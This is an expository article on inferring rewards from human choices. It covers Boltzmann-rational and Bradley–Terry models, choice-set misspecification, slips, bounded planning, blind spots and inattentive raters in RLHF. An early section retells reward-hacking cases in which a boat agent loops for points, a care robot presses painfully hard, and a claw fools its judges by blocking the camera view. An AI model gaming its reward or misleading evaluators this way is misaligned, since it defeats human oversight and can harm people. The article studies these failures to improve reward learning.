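# Modelling Noisy and Suboptimal Human Choices in Reward Inference

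## How a reward is inferred from a person's choice

Reward inference uses a person's choices to estimate what they want. The choice may be a way of performing a task, a push on a robot's arm, or a click on the better of two chatbot answers. The estimate takes the form of a reward function, which scores outcomes or courses of action by how much the person wants them. When the evidence is observed behaviour, usually someone performing the task, researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well.

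### Why not write the reward by hand?

Engineers often design reward functions by hand, which is slow. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose authors explained how they arrived at their reward functions. All eight teams started with a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or the terms until the trained car drove acceptably.

Part of the difficulty is a trade-off described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of methods for writing rewards. A robot that earns a point only for finishing the task may never finish it by chance, and so have nothing to learn from. Points for partial progress solve that problem, but they let the robot collect points without doing the task. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell a well-known case in *AI Finds A Way*. Researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game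 CoastRunners and used the in-game score as the reward, expecting that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, yet scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Newer rewards fail in the same way. In the benchmark study, a simulated care robot did well on the official reward for scratching a patient's itch, even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

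People can object to bad behaviour as soon as they see it, which is a reason to infer a reward from their judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) notes that feedback lets people convey a goal without specifying a reward function, and that judging behaviour can be easier than demonstrating it.

But people's judgements can also be faulty. In another case that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched a simulated claw through a single camera and picked the clips in which it came closest to grasping an object. The trained claw ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. The judges had answered honestly, but the reward inferred from their answers was wrong. A system that learns from choices therefore needs some account of how a person's choices relate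 to what they want, including how the two can differ.

### Options, groundings and choices

Most of the field now uses an account that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) put into a general form in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody presented the person with any.

Jeon and colleagues model a person's feedback as a choice from a set of options, the choice set $C$. The reward function $r$ gives a number to each trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions such as one path of a robot arm. Much feedback is not itself a trajectory, so a grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. For example, $r$ gives no number to the sentence "Do not go over the water", but it does give one to each path that stays off the water. Jeon and colleagues assume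 that the person picks an option whose grounded trajectory approximately maximises reward, and they call feedback that fits this description a reward-rational choice.

Four common kinds of feedback fit it as follows.

| Feedback | Choice set | Explicit or implicit? | What an option grounds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: the person picks the better of two shown options | The two trajectories on the screen | Explicit | Itself |
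| Demonstration: the person performs the task | Every trajectory the person could have performed | Implicit | Itself |
| Correction: the person pushes the moving robot | Every displacement the person could have applied | Implicit | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Implicit | Off: the path so far, then standing still. Nothing: the rest of the planned path |

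The formalism makes it possible to infer something about what a person values from their decision to switch a robot off, although the button press alone seems to carry almost no information. Once the choice set also includes letting the robot carry on, and both options have a grounding, the press becomes a comparison in which the person prefers a robot frozen at this point to the robot's plan.

Corrections need more machinery. A push changes the robot's position at one moment, and Jeon and colleagues ground it by finding the trajectory closest to the original that passes through the new position and keeps the same start and end. The push can still be hard to read. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, give the example of someone dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens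 its path and changes its posture, and any of these could have been the point. In their simulations with a cup beside the laptop, none of the models they tried could learn from movements of the arm that the laptop was the thing to avoid. One of them could when the teacher moved the laptop and left the arm's path alone. (The researchers generated these movements themselves, so the result shows what the feedback can carry, and not yet what ordinary users would do with it.)

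The inferred reward depends as much on the options a person turned down as on the one they took. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a robot must reach a goal and a rug lies in the way. If a person chooses a path around the rug over one across it, the comparison rules out reward functions that favour the rug, but it gives no information about the goal because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug does show that the goal is worth reaching, but only because the assumed choice set includes paths that end elsewhere.

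This makes demonstrations very informative, but also risky. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the space of possible reward functions remained after each kind of feedback. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the least, since each demonstration is preferred to many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the least. Both rankings assume that the teacher never errs and that the system considers the right alternatives, which are not listed in a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set of alternatives may be wrong, and that this may make the inferred reward less accurate.

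Researchers disagree about what the implicit set of options is. When a person corrects a robot by pushing it, Jeon and colleagues treat the push as a choice among all possible pushes. Larian and colleagues, who work within the same formalism, treat it as a choice between the corrected path and the robot's own. Under the first interpretation, the push is evidence that it was about the best one available. Under the second, the same push is evidence only that it improved on the robot's plan.

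### From a choice to a probability

"Approximately maximises" needs a precise meaning, and the usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model. When each option grounds to a single trajectory, the probability that a person with reward function $r$ chooses option $c^*$ from the set $C$ is

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

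The numerator is the exponential of $\beta$ times the reward of the chosen option's trajectory. The denominator sums the same quantity over every option in the set, so that the probabilities sum to one. If an option grounds to a distribution over trajectories, its expected reward replaces $r(\psi(c))$. The rationality coefficient, $\beta$, sets how strongly choices follow reward. The person chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and always picks the best option in the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by modelling a person who settles for a good enough option, but most users adopt it because it is simple and allows for mistakes.

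Adding the same amount to every reward changes none of the probabilities in the formula, so choices reveal only differences in reward. Doubling every reward while halving $\beta$ also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an observer cannot tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences and chooses with more noise, or has mild preferences and chooses with less.

The formula runs from reward to choice. Inference has to run the other way, and for that the system uses Bayes' rule:

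$$P(r \mid c^*) = \frac{P(c^* \mid r, C)\, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c^* \mid r', C)\, P(r')}$$

Here $P(r)$ is the prior, the system's probability for reward function $r$ before it sees the choice, and $P(r \mid c^*)$ is the posterior, its probability for $r$ afterward. The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate reward functions $r'$. For a series of choices, the system multiplies their likelihoods, assuming that the choices are independent given the reward function. Each choice can have its own $\beta$ and its own choice set, so the system can combine evidence from a demonstration, a push and a comparison in one posterior.

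With only two options, $x$ and $y$, that each ground to themselves, the Boltzmann formula shrinks to

$$P(x \mid r, \{x, y\}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta \, [r(x) - r(y)]\big)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The probability of choosing $x$ follows an S-shaped curve, which is at 50% when the rewards are equal and climbs towards 100% as $x$'s advantage in reward grows. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the formula results if a person perceives each option's reward with a random error drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and then picks whichever option looks better. Other error curves are possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and does not assume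 that human values are literally single numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose a person chooses between two paths for a robot arm carrying a mug past a laptop. Path $x$ goes around the laptop, while path $y$ is shorter and passes over it. The system considers two hypotheses and initially assigns each a probability of 50%. Under the first, the person cares about the laptop, and $x$ has one unit more reward than $y$. Under the second, the person wants the short path, and $x$ has one unit less reward than $y$. The person chooses $x$.

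At $\beta = 1$, a person who cares about the laptop chooses $x$ with probability 73%, and a person who wants the short path chooses it by mistake with probability 27%. With equal priors, the posterior for the laptop hypothesis is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73%. At $\beta = 3$, the two likelihoods are 95% and 5%, so the same choice gives a posterior of 95%.

The person's behaviour is the same in both calculations. Each choice of $x$ multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by $e^{\beta}$, so three choices of $x$ at $\beta = 1$ also give it a probability of 95%. A designer who sets $\beta$ to 3 when its true value is 1 in effect counts every choice three times.

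Now suppose the system assumes that the person could also have taken path $z$, which is as long as $x$ but passes much farther from the laptop. If the person cares about the laptop, $z$ is worth two units more than $x$; if the person wants a short path, $z$ and $x$ are equally good. The person still chose $x$, but the posterior for the laptop hypothesis falls from 73% to 35% at $\beta = 1$ and from 95% to 5% at $\beta = 3$.

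This inference is sound if $z$ was available, because someone who worried about the laptop would probably have taken the safer path. But if the person could not reach that far or never noticed $z$, the choice was sensible and the inference is wrong. The higher $\beta$ makes the error worse, because when mistakes are assumed to be rare, the rejection of $z$ counts as stronger evidence.

The system observes the person's choice, but it has to assume the noise parameter $\beta$ and, for most kinds of feedback, the choice set. The actual choice set, $C_H$, holds the options that the person was aware of and could have chosen. The assumed choice set, $C_R$, holds the options that the system puts into the denominator. A difference between the two is called choice set misspecification. A printed list of options reduces this risk but does not remove it because, as Casper and colleagues point out, someone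 who picks a label from the list may have had unlisted labels in mind.

### Where the model is in use

Robotics papers use roughly the formulas above. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from demonstrations under the Boltzmann-rational model and refine the result with comparisons under Bradley–Terry. They give each feature of the task its own $\beta$, where zero means the person paid no attention to that feature. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, convert 876 corrections from 120 people into pairs in which one piece of robot behaviour is preferred to another. They replace the Bradley–Terry curve with one based on the normal distribution.

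The largest use is in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements on pairs of answers, train a reward model (a neural network that scores answers) to agree with them, and then train the language model to score well. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026), Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitating good answers and training with rewards that a program can check. The dataset used to train a reward model can be small. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people, about ten each.

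Some developers are moving away from Bradley–Terry scores. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift in language models towards reward models that write a critique before judging. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, takes two videos together and predicts which one is preferred, whereas a Bradley–Terry model scores each video separately. Agreement with the correct ranking rose from 0.325 to 0.655, where 1 is perfect. This large gain comes from interpreting the videos better, and it does not address whether the person who supplied a label picked the video they actually preferred.

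*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives the standard reward-training rule for language models, which is to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$. Here $r_w$ is the score of the preferred answer, $r_l$ is the score of the rejected one and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model. The labels come from human annotators, a prompted language model, or both. The rule has no $\beta$, the parameter for how reliably the chooser picks the higher-reward option. This amounts to fixing $\beta$ at 1 for every label, so a careful expert's judgement and a tired annotator's misclick get the same weight.

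## Separating slips from poor planning and weak preferences

Suppose someone steers a robot arm carrying a mug, and the mug passes over a laptop. The person may not care much about the laptop. They may also have pushed the joystick the wrong way, planned only the first few movements and run out of room to turn, or never noticed the laptop. The path is the same in every case, but it is good evidence about what the person wants only if they didn't care much about the laptop.

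The Boltzmann-rational model describes only one of these errors well, near-indifference, in which the options are worth about the same to the person and small disturbances settle the choice. A slip is an action that differs from the one the person intended. In limited planning, the person stops searching before finding the good course of action, and in a blind spot, they cannot perceive something relevant. If a system treats all of these as Boltzmann noise, it will infer either a smaller difference in reward or a lower rationality coefficient β.

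*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) assumes that people always act rationally and make no mistakes, and leaves relaxing this assumption to future work.

### Why slips need their own term

Let Δ be the reward of the better of two options minus the reward of the worse one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a wrong choice is 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), which approaches zero as Δ grows. Slips do not disappear in this way, because a finger can hit the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious. The simplest slip model supposes that with probability ε the person picks at random, and otherwise follows the Boltzmann formula:

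$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\exp(\beta\Delta)}$$

The first term is ε/2 because a random pick between two options is right half the time. With *n* options, it would be ε/*n*. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of a choice's probability, and a fitting procedure adds up these logarithms over all the choices. At ε = 10%, the two models compare as follows:

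| βΔ | P(wrong), Boltzmann | P(wrong), with slips | Log-likelihood of a wrong choice, Boltzmann | Log-likelihood of a wrong choice, with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.093 | −3.0 | −2.4 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.052 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 12 | 0.000006 | 0.050 | −12.0 | −3.0 |

The slip term has little effect when the options have similar rewards. When one option is clearly better, it limits the penalty for a single error, which under the Boltzmann model alone would keep growing with the reward gap.

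This lets a single slip dominate a fit. In the earlier laptop example, the two hypotheses always predicted opposite choices, and each choice at β = 1 multiplied the odds by *e*. If the person misclicks on a pair that is 12 units apart instead of one, the Boltzmann model divides the odds by *e*¹², and it takes twelve ordinary choices to restore them. With a 10% slip term, the same misclick divides the odds by 19, and four ordinary choices more than make up for it.

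Slips can also lower the estimate of β. Suppose a person whose true β is 1 answers 100 comparisons, all with a gap of 12, and misclicks once. The Boltzmann model fits best if it predicts 99% accuracy, which requires βΔ = 4.6, so the estimate of β drops to 0.38. For a harder pair with a gap of 1, that β predicts 59% accuracy, but the person's true accuracy is 73%. Adding a slip rate of 2% to the model would account for the error without lowering β.

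Psychophysicists, who measure how small a difference people can perceive, fit similar S-shaped curves and have the same problem. Wichmann and Hill warn in *The Psychometric Function I* that lapses (errors that do not depend on the stimulus) can significantly bias the fitted parameters.

A slip term also appeared early in the training of neural networks from human comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's judgements of clips one to two seconds long. They started from the Bradley–Terry model but assumed a 10% chance that the person responds uniformly at random, for the reason given above, that a rater's chance of error does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme.

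Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% rate and did not report estimating it. They tested their method by removing several of its components, but not the random-response term. The rate is high by the standards of psychophysics, where *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* assumes 2% to cover inattention, blinks and finger errors. It may still have suited contractors who judged hundreds or thousands of pairs at three to five seconds each. The standard rule for training language-model reward models, quoted at the end of the previous section, has no random-response term, which is equivalent to a slip rate of zero.

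### How often people slip, and what a correction adds

Counting slips requires knowing what people meant to do. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 participants to think aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The recordings cover 144 completed games and 136,876 actions. The researchers confirmed 136 cases in which a player's input differed from the one they intended, and the players corrected 134 of them.

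That is about one slip per thousand actions, or slightly less than one per game, since a completed game took about 950 actions on average. Christiano and colleagues' 10% applies to comparisons, each of which is a whole judgement, whereas an action is only a small part of a game. The hundredfold difference therefore does not show that their figure was too high. The count is probably too low, because a slip that left no trace in speech or later behaviour would be hard to confirm, and the dataset leaves out unfinished games, including any that a slip ruined. Leaving out those games also makes the correction rate look better.

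Liu and colleagues also recorded 1,002 attempts that failed to achieve a goal or subgoal, more than seven for every slip. Players recovered from 916 of them. Some of these attempts failed because the players were still discovering the rules, not because they failed to think ahead. One player planned to position an orange object and then a yellow one, but found that moving the yellow one also moved the orange one. In 15 cases, a player accepted a false conclusion about how a game worked, and in 11 of those the player later corrected it. A model with slips as its only source of error would leave most failures in a task like this unexplained.

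A corrected slip is more useful than an uncorrected one. In one of the recordings, a participant clicks just outside a button, sees that nothing happens, and clicks again a little to the side. The second click shows that the participant meant to press the button the first time. In the formalism of Jeon and colleagues, the correction is itself a choice between leaving the error and fixing it, so it is direct evidence about the person's preference. Corrections also help to estimate ε without knowing the reward function. A system that treats the entire sequence as deliberate loses this information and may conclude that the person wanted the detour.

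A person can reverse course because they slipped or because they discovered a flaw in their plan, and the timing of the reversal helps to distinguish the two. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) gives the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. If they turn back after one step, an observer might infer a mistaken action, but if they walk to the bus stop first, a mistaken plan is more likely. A one-off comparison doesn't provide this timing information unless the interface lets people take back an answer.

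### Planning that stops too early

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends on how good the action really is, not on how hard that is to work out. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this problem by comparing an agent's choices in two mazes. The agent prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but heads for the blue star when finding the orange one takes more search. The best route is equally good in both mazes, so Boltzmann noise cannot explain the switch.

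The alternative is to write down a search procedure and treat the amount of searching as unknown. Alanqary and colleagues combine such a procedure with slips. Their simulated agent works as follows:

1. It draws a search budget at random from a distribution in which very short and very long plans are unlikely.
2. It searches forward from its current position, usually exploring the most promising states first, until it reaches the goal or exhausts the budget. A state is promising if the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance is low.
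3. It carries out the resulting plan, which may be incomplete. At each step there is a fixed probability that it takes a random other action instead of the planned one.
4. When the plan runs out, or a slip has taken the agent off course, it draws a new budget and plans again.

To infer a goal, an observer compares how well this process explains the observed moves under each candidate goal.

Alanqary and colleagues tested the bounded-planning model against people's judgements in two games. In the first, an agent had to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. Participants watched 16 prepared sequences of moves and chose the gem or gems they thought the agent wanted. In one sequence, the agent wanted the red gem but used a key too early and locked itself out. Both the participants and the bounded-planning model inferred the goal as soon as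 the agent opened the first door. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. Under the Boltzmann model, the agent has worked out the value of every state in advance, so it is very unlikely to lock itself out by mistake.

Across all sequences in this game, the bounded-planning model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with participants' average judgements. The correlation was 0.86 in the second game, where the agent spelled words with lettered blocks and could temporarily confuse its goal, for example by building "paer" for "pear". In both games the full model matched people better overall than the Boltzmann model did.

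The planning model's advantage depended on the kind of mistake. In the gem game, the Boltzmann model did slightly better on sequences whose only errors were slips. It also did well on the planning mistakes in the block game, perhaps because the agent had to backtrack only one or two actions, which random noise can easily explain. The extra complexity of a planning model is therefore most worthwhile when mistakes are long-lasting or irreversible.

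Leaving one kind of error out of a model can inflate the estimate of another. The full model's best-fitting slip rate was 5% in both games, though this was the lowest of the three values the researchers tried. When they removed limited planning from the model of the block game, the best-fitting slip rate rose to 20%, the highest value tried, because the slip term was now accounting for mistakes that had nothing to do with execution.

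This experiment measures agreement with human observers on sequences the researchers designed. It shows that people interpret mistakes in roughly this way, but it doesn't show how often each kind of mistake occurs in real behaviour.

Jacob and colleagues fitted a planning model to human chess games. They inferred how long each group of players searched before moving, and the inferred search time rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. But prediction hardly improved: the model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for the best rival, which also used search but varied how it explored instead of how long it ran. The gain was much larger in simulated mazes, at 44% against 20% for a Boltzmann model, but there the agents followed the same procedure that the researchers were fitting. Even in the mazes, the model recovered the search budgets almost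 perfectly but still made errors, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the inferred rewards, so knowing how far someone plans does not guarantee that we can infer what they want.

People's planning depth can vary with the task. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's moves before their first backtrack with those of planners that looked one to eight steps ahead. The planner with the minimum depth that the problem required matched people's moves best. An estimate of someone's depth from easy tasks may therefore be too low for hard ones.

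### What the person cannot perceive

A cook who puts sugar in the soup because it looks identical to the salt has misperceived the situation, not slipped or planned badly. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that separates such blind spots from errors of execution. For each feature of the situation, a yes-or-no variable records whether the person can perceive it. In the model, the person assumes a value for any feature they can't perceive and takes the action that would be best if the assumption were true, except that with some probability they act at random. The method then computes a joint posterior over the blind spots and the rate of random action.

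To test the model on people, the researchers gave participants two minutes to study three recipes. Participants then made 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where nothing distinguished the salt from the sugar. About 24% of actions were errors: 7% involved salt or sugar, and 17% had other causes, such as forgetting an ingredient. The model identified exactly the right pair of blind spots about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess.

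This result depended on a reasonable noise rate. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues fixed the rate at 1%, the model treated careless mistakes as additional blind spots and performed very poorly. A fixed rate of 20%, close to the true one, worked about as well as letting the model infer it. But the inferred rate is unreliable. In a simulation with a colour-blind agent, the model gave the correct blind spot a probability of 70%, but its most likely noise rate was 40% when the true rate was 10%. The researchers acknowledge that a blind spot with little noise and no blind spot with a lot of noise can both fit the same data.

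Their system also had information that reward inference lacks, namely the best action in every situation and which of the person's actions were errors. If the goal is unknown, another explanation to rule out is that the cook likes sweet soup. And if the person fails to perceive an entire option, such as a safer path for the robot arm, that option is not in their actual choice set.

### Signs that tell the kinds apart

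The kinds of error differ in where they occur and in what makes them go away.

| Kind of error | Where it occurs | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | Mostly between options of similar reward | The answer changes when the question comes up again |
| Slip | At about the same rate however large the reward gap | The person reverses it quickly when they can |
| Limited planning | More often when the good option takes more search, even at the same reward gap | Backtracking comes late; more time or a hint helps |
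| Blind spot | Wherever the unperceived feature matters | The same mistake recurs until someone points the feature out |

People can report near-indifference themselves if the interface allows it. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as equally good, in which case the label counted half for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case they discarded the pair. Without these options, a rater has to express indifference as a preference. (A rater may also call two clips equal after missing the difference between them, which is a separate problem.)

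Slips are harder to identify because the reward gap usually comes from the fitted reward function, so an apparent error on a pair with a large gap may mean that the function is wrong. Psychophysicists avoid this problem with catch trials, questions so easy that a wrong answer probably reflects a lapse. In reward inference, a catch trial could pair a completed task with an obvious failure. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that a person with a lapse rate of 5% levels off at 97.5% correct, since half of the random answers are right.

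A reliable estimate takes many such questions. In *Psychophysics with children*, most participants made no errors in 16 catch trials, and a single error corresponded to a lapse rate of 12.5%. But someone who answers at random 10% of the time still has a 44% chance of getting all 16 right, and bringing that chance below 5% would take 59 questions. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* notes that errors on the easiest questions can also come from poor perception or from questions that were not easy enough, and counts as lapses only the errors that remain where the curve has levelled off.

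With enough data and a known objective, one model can estimate several kinds of error together. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) had people each play 40 games of Four-in-a-Row against a computer. Their model has separate parameters for when players stop searching, how often they overlook a pattern on the board and how often they move at random. It also adds noise to the value of each position, which accounts for choices between moves of nearly equal value. Ten patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, overlooked more patterns and planned less deeply than eight patients with damage elsewhere. But the parameter for random moves is a poor measure of slips, because Holton and colleagues include it mainly to keep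 the fit numerically stable.

The players' objective was to win, so the researchers did not have to infer it. A designer who has to infer the objective can first measure a person's errors on tasks with a known goal, then assume that the same error model holds elsewhere. That assumption is safer for physical slips on the same controls than for planning depth, because people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem.

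## Comparisons in which people miss the difference

People also adjust how carefully they look. A rater with a hundred pairs of chatbot answers to judge won't check every claim, and may not notice that one of two fluent answers gives a dangerous drug dose. If most raters miss the error, the votes on that pair split almost evenly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split means two answers are worth about the same, so the dangerous answer gets nearly the same reward as the safe one.

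*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why people's choices might split evenly between two options. The options may be close in value, or the difference between them may be hidden, so that it is large but takes effort to find. People who judge chatbot answers do seem to miss hidden differences. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators skimmed and matched keywords, and had difficulty detecting logical contradictions and subtle biases.

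### When looking carefully has a cost

Xing starts from rational inattention, an economic theory in which a person gains from choosing the better option but pays for the information used to choose it. Take one comparison between options 0 and 1, and let ω stand for the evidence that bears on it, such as whether the dose is right. The person does not know ω at the start. They adopt a rule π(*a* | ω), which gives the probability of choosing option *a* when the evidence is ω, and they pick the rule that maximises

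$$\mathbb{E}[u(a,\omega)] - \kappa\, I(\omega; a)$$

Here *u* is the payoff from the choice. *I*(ω; *a*) is the mutual information between the evidence and the choice, which measures how closely the choice follows the evidence and is zero for someone who ignores it. κ measures how much effort each unit of information takes. It is low when one answer is in the wrong language, and high when spotting the error takes specialist knowledge.

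If the best rule gives both options some chance, it satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(1\mid\omega)}{\pi(0\mid\omega)} = \log\frac{\bar\pi(1)}{\bar\pi(0)} + \frac{1}{\kappa}\,[u(1,\omega)-u(0,\omega)]$$

The left-hand side is the log odds of choosing option 1, which are 0 for an even split and about 1.1 for a split of 75 to 25. π̄(*a*) is the probability of choosing *a*, averaged over all the evidence the person might have seen. The first term on the right is therefore a general tendency towards one option, and the second is the difference in payoff divided by the cost of information.

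Xing's model of votes has the same shape:

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

The log odds of the vote are ℓ, and Δ is the true gap in reward, as the person would judge it after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier, β, corresponds to 1/κ. It serves as the rationality coefficient from the earlier sections, but now varies by comparison. The default, η, covers influences unrelated to the true gap, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left.

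Suppose there is no default. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.2, 55% of votes go to the better option. With β = 0.05 and a gap of 4, the share is also 55%, although the same gap would give 98% at β = 1.

Xing acknowledges that the theory motivates this model but does not imply it. The formula with κ gives the probability of a choice for one state of the evidence, which the person did not know in advance. The overall vote share averages over those states, so the formula alone does not give it. If the gap were fixed and known beforehand, the person would have nothing to find out and would simply take the better option. Xing therefore assumes the simpler formula and lets η absorb the effects of order, format and salience. The results below follow from that assumption and hold for anything that makes β vary between comparisons, including expertise and eyesight.

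There is some direct evidence that β varies between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known. The fitted β ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another, a sixfold difference that a single β for everyone would hide. Judging bars is much simpler than judging chatbot answers, so β may not vary by the same amount there.

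### A test for cycles

If every comparison has the same β and no default, limited attention does little harm beyond requiring more votes. The inferred rewards are the true ones multiplied by β, so their order is right. When β differs between comparisons, the votes may not fit any reward function.

The test for this uses the fact that under Bradley–Terry the log odds of a vote are a difference between two scores. Going round a loop of three options, the scores cancel:

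$$\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA} = (r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A) = 0$$

Xing also shows the converse, that if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of compared options, some set of scores reproduces all the votes exactly. These scores are unique, except that a constant can be added to all of them. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces the loop condition to work by Good in 1955. It also states the condition as the "product rule", which requires that A beating B, B beating C and C beating A are together exactly as probable as the three opposite results.

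Votes can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when the majorities give a consistent ranking. Suppose A beats B with 60% of the vote, B beats C with 88%, and A beats C with 60%. The majorities rank A first, B second and C last. But the first two results have log odds of 0.4 and 2, so Bradley–Terry requires log odds of 2.4 for A against C, or 92% of the vote. The log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 2 instead of 0.

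A more serious failure would be majority preferences that form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because then not even a ranking would fit. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that the usual tests take the absence of cycles as their null hypothesis, so failing to find a cycle is not evidence that there are none. Toyoda's test takes the presence of a cycle as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it supports a consistent ranking. The test would suit a designer who needs only the order of the options, but it requires the same number of votes on every pair, which few preference datasets have.

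The inferred reward can be wrong even when the votes pass the cycle test, because the test detects only uneven attention. If raters favour neat formatting by the same amount in every comparison, the sums are still zero, but the scores include a bonus for formatting. If no rater ever notices factual errors, the votes are consistent with a reward function that ignores errors, so they also pass.

### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

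Designers usually fit Bradley–Terry without running the cycle test, and the fit produces scores whether or not the data would pass. In Xing's three-option example, those scores rank the second-best option first. The true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and ε is a small positive number.

| Comparison | True gap | Attention multiplier | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε |
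| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

This could happen if B and C were two drafts of the same text, so the difference between them stood out, while A was organised differently and had to be read in full.

When the log odds are small, fitting Bradley–Terry by maximum likelihood is approximately a least-squares problem: the fit brings the differences between scores as close as possible to the observed log odds, giving each pair weight in proportion to its votes. Suppose the three pairs receive equal numbers of votes, and set C's score to zero. The fit then minimises

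$$(r_A-r_B-\varepsilon)^2+(r_A-\varepsilon)^2+(r_B-5\varepsilon)^2$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> to zero gives

$$2r_A-r_B=2\varepsilon, \qquad 2r_B-r_A=4\varepsilon$$

The solution is *r*<sub>A</sub> = 8ε/3 and *r*<sub>B</sub> = 10ε/3, so B ranks above A, even though the majority is right in all three comparisons, including the direct one between A and B. The comparisons with C cause the error. B's obvious win raises B's score, while A's narrow win, in the comparison that got the least attention, keeps A's score down.

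The reversal also occurs with an exact fit. At ε = 0.4, the vote shares are the 60%, 88% and 60% used above, and the exact fit predicts that A gets 47% of the vote against B when it really gets 60%. More votes would not help, because the calculation already uses the true vote shares.

Changing the mix of questions does help. If the A–B pair receives more than twice as many votes as each of the other pairs, the least-squares fit puts A first again. Two teams could therefore show the same raters the same three options and infer opposite rankings because they asked about the pairs in different proportions.

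### What votes alone cannot separate

A more flexible model might seem to solve the problem by estimating reward, attention and defaults together. But the votes do not contain enough information for this. Suppose 55% of raters choose option 1, which corresponds to log odds of 0.2. All of the following produce that result:

| True gap Δ | Attention β | Default η | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
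| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | Option 1 is slightly better |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | Option 1 is much better, but most raters can't tell |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | The options are equal, and raters lean towards option 1 by habit |
| −1 | 1 | 1.2 | Option 1 is worse, but looks better |

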